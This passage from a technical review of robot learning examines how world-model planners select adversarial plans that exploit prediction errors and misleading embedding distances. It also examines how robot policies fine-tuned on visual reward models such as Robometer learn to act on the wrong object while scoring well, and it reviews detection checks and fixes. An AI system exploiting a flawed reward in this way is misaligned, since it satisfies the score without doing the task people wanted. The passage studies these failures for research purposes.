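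This did not show up in the usual training statistics, because the model's error on held-out data was normal. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 82% and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original positions made almost no difference.

Four of the seven high rates in the table come from Wall. Zhang and Li describe the same mismatch in the Wall data released with JEPA-WM, so the table may overstate how common the problem is with correct data. But LeWorldModel learns only from images and actions, so wrong position labels cannot explain its rates on Cube and Reacher.

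Limiting actions to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but had no effect on Cube, where only 3% of the actions were outside the range. The planner can also combine actions within the range into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

Tian and colleagues then tried to detect adversarial plans without executing them. They measured each detector by the probability that it gives a random failed plan a higher warning score than a random successful one, so guessing would get 0.5. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example got 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. Detectors based on the prediction reached at most 0.63 (on Cube), as did detectors based on the size of the actions (on Wall).

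These detectors fail because the search has already selected plans whose predicted outcomes look right. On Wall, all but one of the failed plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions agree with its predicted states. A small network learns from real recordings to estimate the action that led from one embedding to the next. The planner then applies this network to the predicted embeddings. If a plan includes a large movement but its predicted states show a small one, the network's estimate will not match the planned action.

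All three world models predict one embedding for every block of five actions. Many blocks lead to the same place, as when going right and then up has the same result as going up and then right, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. In TwoRoom, a network that estimated each action separately did no better than always guessing the average, while one that estimated the sum was almost perfect.

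The mismatch r of a plan is the average squared difference between the estimated and the planned sums. The planner adds it to the predicted cost ĉ:

new cost = ĉ + β · (σ(ĉ) / σ(r)) · r

Here σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round, which puts the two terms on the same scale, and β is the weight of the mismatch. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.02 and a good plan has 0.05. If their weighted mismatches are 0.10 and 0.01, the totals are 0.12 and 0.06, and the planner chooses the good plan. It's enough that the mismatch tends to be larger for adversarial plans than for good ones, even if it doesn't reliably identify the adversarial ones.

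The table shows the success rates of single plans with CEM. The middle column shows the success rate CEM would have if someone knew the best round to stop at.

| Task and model | CEM, 30 rounds | CEM at its best round | CEM with round-trip check, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 39% | 56% | 76% |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 64% | 68% | 79% |
| TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 77% | 80% | 81% |

On the Wall task, the check lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10% without correcting the position labels. With MPPI and JEPA-WM on the same task, success rose from 56% to 94%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in the cases Tian and colleagues measured.

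With replanning, the gain on Wall shrinks to one percentage point (88% to 89%), partly because the standard setup stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. On Cube, success still rises from 70% to 81%.

The check can also lower the success rate. It reduced success from 67% to 52% on Push-T with JEPA-WM, a sound planner, and from 100% to 92% in PointMaze with DINO-WM. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and not applying the check to sound planners.

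The check also cannot correct a bad distance measure. A plan that leads exactly where the model predicts will pass, because its actions match its predicted states, even if the final scene only resembles the goal.

### When the distance points the wrong way

A test with real images can show where a planner that makes no prediction errors would go if it followed an embedding distance. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) rendered an image of a ball at every possible position in two mazes. They measured the distance from each image's embedding to that of a goal image. They did this with DINOv2 and with I-JEPA, an encoder that learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of an image.

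With both encoders, embedding distance was often a useful guide near the goal. Farther away, it could be smaller on the wrong side of a wall than at the doorway the ball had to pass through. In DotWall, a maze with two rooms, a planner using I-JEPA reached the goal in 21 of 25 cases when it started in the same room as the goal, but in only 6 of 25 when it started in the other room.

The distance thus causes the planner to get stuck before it reaches the goal, as in the earlier example of the arm and the shut door. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) lists failure to open a door in Meta-World among the planning failures caused by scoring.

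*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) provides further evidence that perfect predictions would not be enough. A planner that looked five steps ahead in the real simulator succeeded in 92% of cases when its target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range over which the model could guide planning.

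LeWorldModel shows a similar gap in TwoRoom, where it reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three versions of the model. The one with the least accurate predictions was the best at reaching distant goals.

### Information that the distance hardly uses

Embedding distance can be a poor guide to the goal even when the encoder has captured the relevant information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, tested LeWorldModel on distant goals in TwoRoom, where it succeeded in 7.0% of episodes, and in 10% even when the goal was in the same room. Yet a linear function could read the agent's position from the embedding with an error of about 1.8 pixels.

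To explain this, they split the difference d between the predicted and the goal embedding into two parts at right angles to each other. P projects d onto the directions that the linear function uses to read the position:

‖d‖² = ‖Pd‖² + ‖(I − P)d‖²

The position part made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance. In a related set of episodes, ordinary planning succeeded in 1.7% of cases, planning with the position part alone in 90.8%, and planning with only the rest in 1.7%. A much larger search with the ordinary distance succeeded in only 2.5%.

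LeWorldModel's training may partly explain this small share. It pushes the embeddings to vary equally in all 192 directions. If they did, any two directions would account for 2/192, or about 1%, of the average squared distance. The agent's position can be described with two numbers, so it would have little influence on the distance even if the embedding represented it perfectly.

Embedding distances can also stop growing as scenes become more different. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) moved the block in rendered Push-T scenes and measured how far LeWorldModel's embedding moved. A 16-pixel shift produced 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and a 32-pixel shift produced 88%. When the block is far from its goal, moving it somewhat closer therefore barely changes the score. In the same study, changes to the goal picture too small for people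 to notice cut success on Push-T from 87% to 32%, while random noise of twice the size barely reduced it. Someone would have to tamper with the picture to make such changes, because the planner's search can alter only the actions.

A planner's success also depends on which state in its plan it scores. LeWorldModel scores the state at the end of the plan, but it may execute only the beginning before replanning. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, by Vesessook and Yang, reports that scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead fixed planning on Push-T and TwoRoom. Some failures that seem to be caused by a bad model may therefore come from scoring a state the agent never reaches.

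### Learning a better distance

Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the distance without changing the encoder, the predictor or the search. They trained a small network to estimate how many steps lie between two images of the same recorded trajectory. For images from steps i and j, the training target is

y = |i − j|

The planner then ranks candidates by how few further steps they seem to need to reach the goal. This measure can account for walls, because an agent on the wrong side of one needs many steps to reach a point close to it in the image. In TwoRoom, success on distant goals rose from 7.0% to 96.7%. Training on randomly shuffled step counts gave 0% success, so the gain came from the information in the recordings.

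The recordings have to cover the situations the planner will face. In one test, a network trained on recordings with few trips through the doorway succeeded in 0% of episodes, and adding more trips raised this to 100%. A network trained only on images at most 50 steps apart succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 97.5% for one trained on whole trajectories. The method also failed when the wall ran in a different direction than in the recordings.

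Mylonas and Spyropoulos used their planner's own attempts to learn a better distance measure. They left I-JEPA and the predictor unchanged and trained a small network, called an adapter, that transforms the embeddings before the planner compares them. Like the triplet loss described earlier, their loss compares an earlier and a later image from the same successful attempt and pushes the later one closer to the goal. Training starts with attempts that begin near the goal, where the original distance works well. The adapter trained on those attempts then guides attempts that begin farther away. Failed attempts also provide some comparisons, based on how close their images lie to successful routes.

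On 50 new cases per maze, success rose from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also checked how often the distance ranked pairs of DotWall positions in the same order as the shortest route to the goal. In mazes with the wall and doorway moved, agreement rose from 71.9% to 85.8%, so the adapter had learned more than a single layout.

For DotWall, this took 6,121 attempts and, like Fu and colleagues' corrections to similarity rewards, a signal that showed whether each attempt had succeeded.

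### Why better ranking may not raise success

Learned distances have helped most in mazes, where the main difficulty is finding a route. On Push-T, Li, Wang and colleagues trained a network on the simulator's measurements of the task, which are more informative than step counts. Combined with the original distance, the network ranked candidates much better, but success rose only from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps away and from 16.0% to 22.0% for those 75 steps away. They attribute the remaining failures to prediction, contact with the block, the search and difficulty recovering from mistakes.

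Zhang and Li rebuilt the step-counting network for PointMaze and found no gain in planning success. The network cut average regret from 2.64 to 1.33 on a fixed set of candidates. But success fell from 33 to 28 of 48 episodes when the network chose among the planner's final candidates, and to 21 when it guided the whole search.

The ball's speed may explain this. Zhang and Li looked at cases in which the planner's own choice succeeded and the network's choice failed. In 25 of 28 such cases, the network's plan ended closer to the goal if they counted speed as well as position. A fast-moving ball needs more steps to match the goal state, but the success test checks only position. The network therefore ranked candidates better by a measure that the success test doesn't use.

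Zhang and Li also trained a network for Push-T to predict how much of the target area the block would cover. It captured about half of the improvement possible with perfect selection, but no episode succeeded with or without it. In the episodes used to train the network, no candidate reached the required coverage of 95%, so there was no successful candidate for better ranking to select.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method that reshapes LeWorldModel's embedding space during training so that distances better reflect progress toward the goal. SCALE raised success on both manipulation and navigation tasks.

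Hara and Suzuki instead add a training target for each quantity in the success test, such as the position of the hand or the object. A linear function, discarded after training, has to recover these quantities from both the real and the predicted embeddings. The added targets raised LeWorldModel's success rate by 3.5 percentage points on Push-T, 3.4 on Cube and 5.05 on stacking blocks.

The effect of the added loss depends on which quantities it targets. In a planner modeled on DINO-WM, training on the hand's position raised stacking success by 7.1 points, but training only on the object's position lowered it by 7.7. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, success fell even though the embeddings came to represent the target quantities more precisely. The added loss makes these quantities easier to read from an embedding, but it does not control how much they affect the distance that the planner minimizes.

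## Robot policies fine-tuned against trained visual reward models

CLIP and DINOv2 were not trained to judge whether a robot has finished a task, so an obvious remedy for their errors is to train a model to do that. Such a visual reward model scores an attempt using camera images and a written instruction. Roboticists use these models to fine-tune policies that already succeed some of the time. The models help robots improve, but a policy can still learn to act on the wrong object while its success rate rises.

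### How the reward models score an attempt

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter vision-language model on more than a million recordings of robots and people, including many failed attempts. From eight frames of an attempt, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the robot has finished. Given two videos, it also estimates which one shows the task done better.

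In a successful recording with T frames, the target for progress at frame t is t/T. Failed recordings need no progress target, because the model only has to learn that a success at the same task is better. Liang and colleagues also pair videos of different tasks and set the progress to zero for the video that doesn't match the instruction. They play parts of successful recordings backward to teach the model that progress can be undone.

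In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to give each attempt a single score from 1 to 5 for how it ends. Most of their recordings showed successes, so they made failures by pairing videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut some videos off early.

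LIV, the model Fu, Zhang and colleagues used for their door-opening arm, gives an ordinary similarity reward, the cosine between the embeddings of the instruction and the last camera image.

Training with RoboReward and Robometer has raised the success rates of real robots. With the larger RoboReward model, a robot arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person judged each attempt instead, the same training reached 75% and 90%. On another arm, Liang and colleagues used Robometer to raise success at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85%, while the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

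Liang and colleagues blame RoboReward's lower result on false positives. The model often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo and colleagues studied what happens to such mistakes when a policy trains on Robometer's score. A simulated robot has to open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

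The researchers started from a policy trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run. The only reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same starting policy using the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. Each trained policy then made 512 attempts. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

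| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs. Luo and colleagues then added three runs for each reward. Across all eight, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's measurement (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6).

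The published recipe also uses Robometer's progress estimates and ends an episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. Every step before that is penalized, so ending early increases the total reward. In recordings from a related experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes.

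In a second study, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared the policy's behavior before and after Robometer training from the same starting conditions. Over five runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training therefore mostly replaced attempts that achieved little, some with successes and others with wrong-object failures.

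The policies behaved similarly on a real arm and cabinet, without further training. Luo and colleagues ran 120 attempts for each kind of policy:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The increase in success after Robometer training is small enough to be due to chance. The increase in wrong-object failures is not.

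### Why high accuracy did not prevent this

A common measure of a reward model is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success higher than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Robometer reached 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts, but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures, and the AUROC against the remaining 352 was 0.914:

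0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

If Robometer had guessed at random between successes and wrong-object failures, the total would still have been 0.84. The test mostly measures whether the model can recognize attempts in which the robot makes no progress.

Those attempts also explain why training made the mistake more common. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Under the reweighting rule derived earlier, a class of attempts becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Both classes were far above it, so the rule favored the failures even though Robometer scored the wrong drawer slightly below the right one.

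Across 20,992 attempts by the second starting policy and its trained versions, wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for successes. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 opened the wrong drawer. The overall AUROC was still 0.813.

To test what determined Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. Scores fell to almost zero when the instruction was to pick up a cup. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening averaged 0.75 and videos of the top drawer opening averaged 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depends on whether the robot is opening a drawer, but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward made the same error, with average scores of 4.91 and 4.83 out of 5.

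This happened even though both models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction. Liang and colleagues pair videos from different tasks, but most of these pairs presumably differ in more obvious ways than which of two drawers moves. RoboReward's altered instructions keep the scene the same, so they could teach the distinction, but there were evidently too few of the right kind. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

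Their results also qualify a finding by Lee and colleagues, who trained policies on three simulated tasks with several versions of a reward model. Versions that were more accurate on recorded attempts produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Accuracy may well predict how much success will improve, but because it is an average, it is of little use for spotting a particular failure.

### What happened with LIV

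Luo and colleagues also trained policies on LIV, but in a more restricted way. They used diffusion policies, which turn random noise into movements step by step. In the LIV runs, the policy stayed fixed, and training changed only how often it started from each of 24 noise sequences. The robot could therefore learn to favor some of its existing behaviors but not develop new ones.

One task was to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while leaving another cube alone. The other cube was either blue or nearly the same red. Training used both colors, and the researchers then tested each color separately. Adding up the four runs gives 256 attempts with the blue cube:

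| Policy | Stacked the red cube | Stacked the blue cube |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | 28% |
| Trained on LIV | 6% | 69% |
| Trained on true success | 88% | 7% |

With LIV as the reward, the success rate collapsed and most attempts stacked the wrong cube. The similarity score rose in all four runs, by about 0.007 on average. In the policies trained on true success, the score fell by about the same amount, so LIV gave lower scores for doing the task properly. These differences are tiny, but training rescales the rewards, so they can still determine what the robot learns.

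The instruction asked for red and the robot stacked blue, so confusion between similar colors cannot explain the result. With the nearly red cube, which should be easier to confuse with red, LIV training did not increase wrong-object failures in any of the four runs. It did not reliably increase success either.

On the drawer task, none of six LIV runs increased wrong-object failures, but this is only limited reassurance because none reliably increased success either. In four runs, the similarity score rose by about 0.02 while the robot opened the wrong drawer less often. The policy had shifted toward attempts that scored higher on similarity but opened neither drawer as required.

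Robometer also did badly on the drawer task in this restricted setup. In two of the five runs, which used a different learning algorithm from the other three, successes fell from 22 to 8 of 128 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. Training had concentrated on the few noise sequences with the highest scores. The researchers used the second starting policy, for which Robometer scored the wrong drawer above the right one, so stronger optimization replaced successes as well as ordinary failures with wrong-object failures.

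### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting rule uses only the scores and outcomes of the initial policy's attempts. Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that someone can run before any training:

1. Run the initial policy.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with.

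If the wrong-object failures score higher, the check predicts that training will make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the studies, about a tenth or less of what a single training run needs.

The last step requires knowing which attempts the policy can substitute for one another. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the overall average. In cube stacking, the initial policy chooses a cube mainly by its position. Stacking the wrong cube is therefore an alternative to stacking the right one, so it is compared with successes.

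Before fine-tuning the full policy on Robometer, Luo and colleagues predicted the results for three arrangements of the cubes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of two positions, whichever cube that was. They predicted more wrong stacks when the nearly red cube was in that position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. With the two cubes swapped, they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared.

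The table includes these tests and the drawer studies. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task and reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score, competing attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17%, 20% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14%, 26% |
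| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14%, 25% |
| Stacking, wrong cube in second position, nearly red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20%, 69% |
| Stacking, wrong cube in first position, nearly red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, wrong cube in second position, nearly red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18%, 0% |

All seven predictions were correct, though the researchers made the first two only after training.

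The last arrangement shows how much the check depends on identifying the competing attempts. It has the same nearly red cube in the same position as the arrangement that went wrong, so a check of those attempts alone would again predict an increase. But the policy chooses one position for both colors, and Robometer scored the blue cube so low that the combined average favored the right position. Luo and colleagues predicted this correctly because they had studied how the policy chooses. Someone who ran the four steps without that knowledge might not have.

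The check also covers only failures someone has thought to label. Jiang and colleagues could not have used it to predict that their Minecraft agents would end up looking at the sky unless they had listed that outcome and the untrained agents had already done it often enough to measure. On a real robot, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. Robometer's scores for the initial drawer policy's 120 real attempts averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have predicted the problem there too.

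### Putting the other objects back before scoring

A wrong-object failure scores well because an object moved that should have stayed still. In a simulator, one can undo that movement before calculating the reward. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting pose, and render the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show the robot beside an unchanged cabinet.

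On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The check now predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. After training, they rose by only 1.9 points and success rose by 14.1, almost exactly as with the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, these drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original frames.

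Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the policy much worse, and only 25 of 512 attempts succeeded after training. Of the 88 initial successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

This repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. A robot that trains in the real world cannot score the same episode with the upper drawer left unmoved.

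Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the correct instruction. This resembles goal-baseline regularization, which removes what a goal sentence shares with a more general one. It backfired because naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that opened the middle one. The difference ranked a success above a wrong-object failure only 19% of the time.

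A small classifier trained on 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator worked much better. Fine-tuning the second policy with the classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave about the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable on this task once labels were available.

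### Rewriting the instruction

A general vision-language model can also provide a reward when given a video and asked whether the robot has finished. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used this method to train a simulated arm to place a nut on a peg. The model output 1 or 0 at every step. The reward rose during training, but in five runs the robot never completed the task.

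Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction and leaves the model unchanged. They take three successful demonstrations in simulation, or ten on a real robot, and cut each one off at every time step. This gives many short clips, each with a label for whether the task was already done at the end. A second model sees examples of the first model's errors and proposes a new instruction. If the new instruction scores better, it replaces the old one:

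score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognizing successes. An instruction that always produced the answer 0 would get a score of 1, so the whole search is repeated ten times to keep it from getting stuck on such an instruction.

| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded, before and after | Finished clips rewarded, before and after |
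|---|---|---|
| Moving a can to its place | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Placing a square nut on a peg | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |

The second row helps explain the failed training runs. With the original instruction, the model rewarded 5.3% of unfinished clips but only 0.6% of finished ones, so completing the task would have lowered the robot's chance of a reward.

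In simulation tests that gave the reward only at the end of each episode, Gumbsch and colleagues report that policies trained with the rewritten instructions increased success by up to 40%. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and similar to that of a policy trained on a hand-written test of success.

The model may still have blind spots despite its false positive rate of zero on these clips. All the clips come from successful demonstrations, so even the unfinished ones show a robot partway through doing the task correctly. None shows a robot opening the wrong drawer or hovering in front of a handle for the whole episode. Some of the new instructions also describe incidental features. Under one of them, a box counts as closed only if the robot has lifted it off the table. Gumbsch and colleagues found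 that different instructions led to similar success rates, but they warn that an instruction could fit a few demonstrations too closely and fail when the view changes.

### Retraining the classifier on the policy's own states

Robometer, RoboReward and the rewritten instructions all stay fixed while the policy trains, so a policy that finds a false positive can keep using it. An older method updates the reward as the policy changes. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, call it VICE. A person supplies examples of the finished task, and the program repeats three steps:

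1. Run the current policy and collect the states it visits.
2. Train a classifier to tell the person's examples from those states.
3. Update the policy to reach states that the classifier takes for the person's examples.

Suppose the policy gets a high score when the gripper is in front of a shut door. It then visits that state more often, and each visit gives the classifier another example of failure. The classifier's score for that state falls, so the policy has to reach other states to score well.

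Real successes also enter the training data as failures. For a state x, an ideal classifier trained on equally many examples of both kinds gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) is how common the state is among the person's examples and q(x) is how common it is among the policy's states. If a shut door never occurs among the examples, p is zero and so is D, however often the policy visits it. If the policy succeeds so consistently that its states match the examples, p and q are equal and D is 0.5. Successes therefore keep an advantage even though the classifier also sees them labeled as failures.

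Fu, Singh and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once on states from a random policy, and with a reward of 1 for being in the goal region. The table shows the final distance to the goal, averaged over five runs, when the agent had to reach the goal at least once.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
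| Walking a four-legged robot to a point | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object to a point | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The fixed classifier failed on the walking and pushing tasks. VICE came closer to the goal on both than training with the true success reward did. Fu, Singh and colleagues attribute this to VICE's classifier rewarding states that are nearly right. However, the walking results varied widely between runs, and VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 example states.

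In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) used VICE to train a real four-fingered hand to turn objects, with 400 example images per task. They note that instability is a common problem with methods like VICE, which train two networks against each other, and they found two corrections essential. One trains the classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, and the other penalizes outputs that change too sharply when the image changes slightly. With both corrections, the hand learned to turn a three-pronged object into a chosen pose in about 80% of attempts.

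Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) still offered VICE as an option in *SERL*, their general-purpose software package for training real robots, and they recommend it when a policy might find states that fool the classifier. For their own three tasks, however, they used ordinary binary classifiers or a hand-written reward based on the arm's position, and all three policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts. Each policy started from 20 demonstrations and trained for less than an hour, which may have left little opportunity to find false positives.

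### How much of this applies to plain similarity

The reweighting rule applies to scores from any source, so the check before training also works for a similarity reward. Luo and colleagues tested the underlying formula on 26 combinations of training run and cube color in the restricted setup, including those with LIV. They set the optimization pressure to match the rise in reward. The predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Because they derived the pressure from the finished runs, this result supports the formula but is not a forecast.

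The size of the effect seen with Robometer does not carry over to LIV. Robometer gives low scores to attempts that achieve little and high scores to anything that looks like opening a drawer, and this gap causes both the improvement and the mistake. LIV's scores differed much less between outcomes, and which failures became more common depended on the task and on the color of a cube. Luo and colleagues never fine-tuned a full policy on LIV, so its effect on a policy that can learn new movements is unknown.

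Gumbsch and colleagues tested another similarity reward, RoboCLIP, on four simulated tasks. RoboCLIP compares the embedding of a video of the robot's attempt with that of a demonstration. Policies trained with it achieved no meaningful success, and neither did policies trained with RoboReward, a reward model trained on data from real robots. Training a model to judge robots therefore does not guarantee better rewards in scenes unlike its training data.

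Some of these remedies suit plain embedding similarity better than others. Moving unnamed objects back works with any score computed from images, but it would not have helped with the arm that stopped in front of the shut door, because no other object had moved. Rewriting a goal sentence is possible with CLIP, but Demo2Reward's instructions rely on conditions and exceptions, which CLIP's text encoder probably represents poorly. Retraining a classifier, as VICE does, can correct a score only if the classifier's input distinguishes success from failure. If the classifier receives a frozen embedding that is the same for an open and a shut door, lowering the score of one also lowers the score of the other.

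Planners need a stricter version of the check because they keep only the highest-scoring candidates. One option is to execute random candidates and see what the top-scoring ones achieve. A good result may still be too optimistic, since Zhang and Li's planners chose worse among the candidates left at the end of a search.
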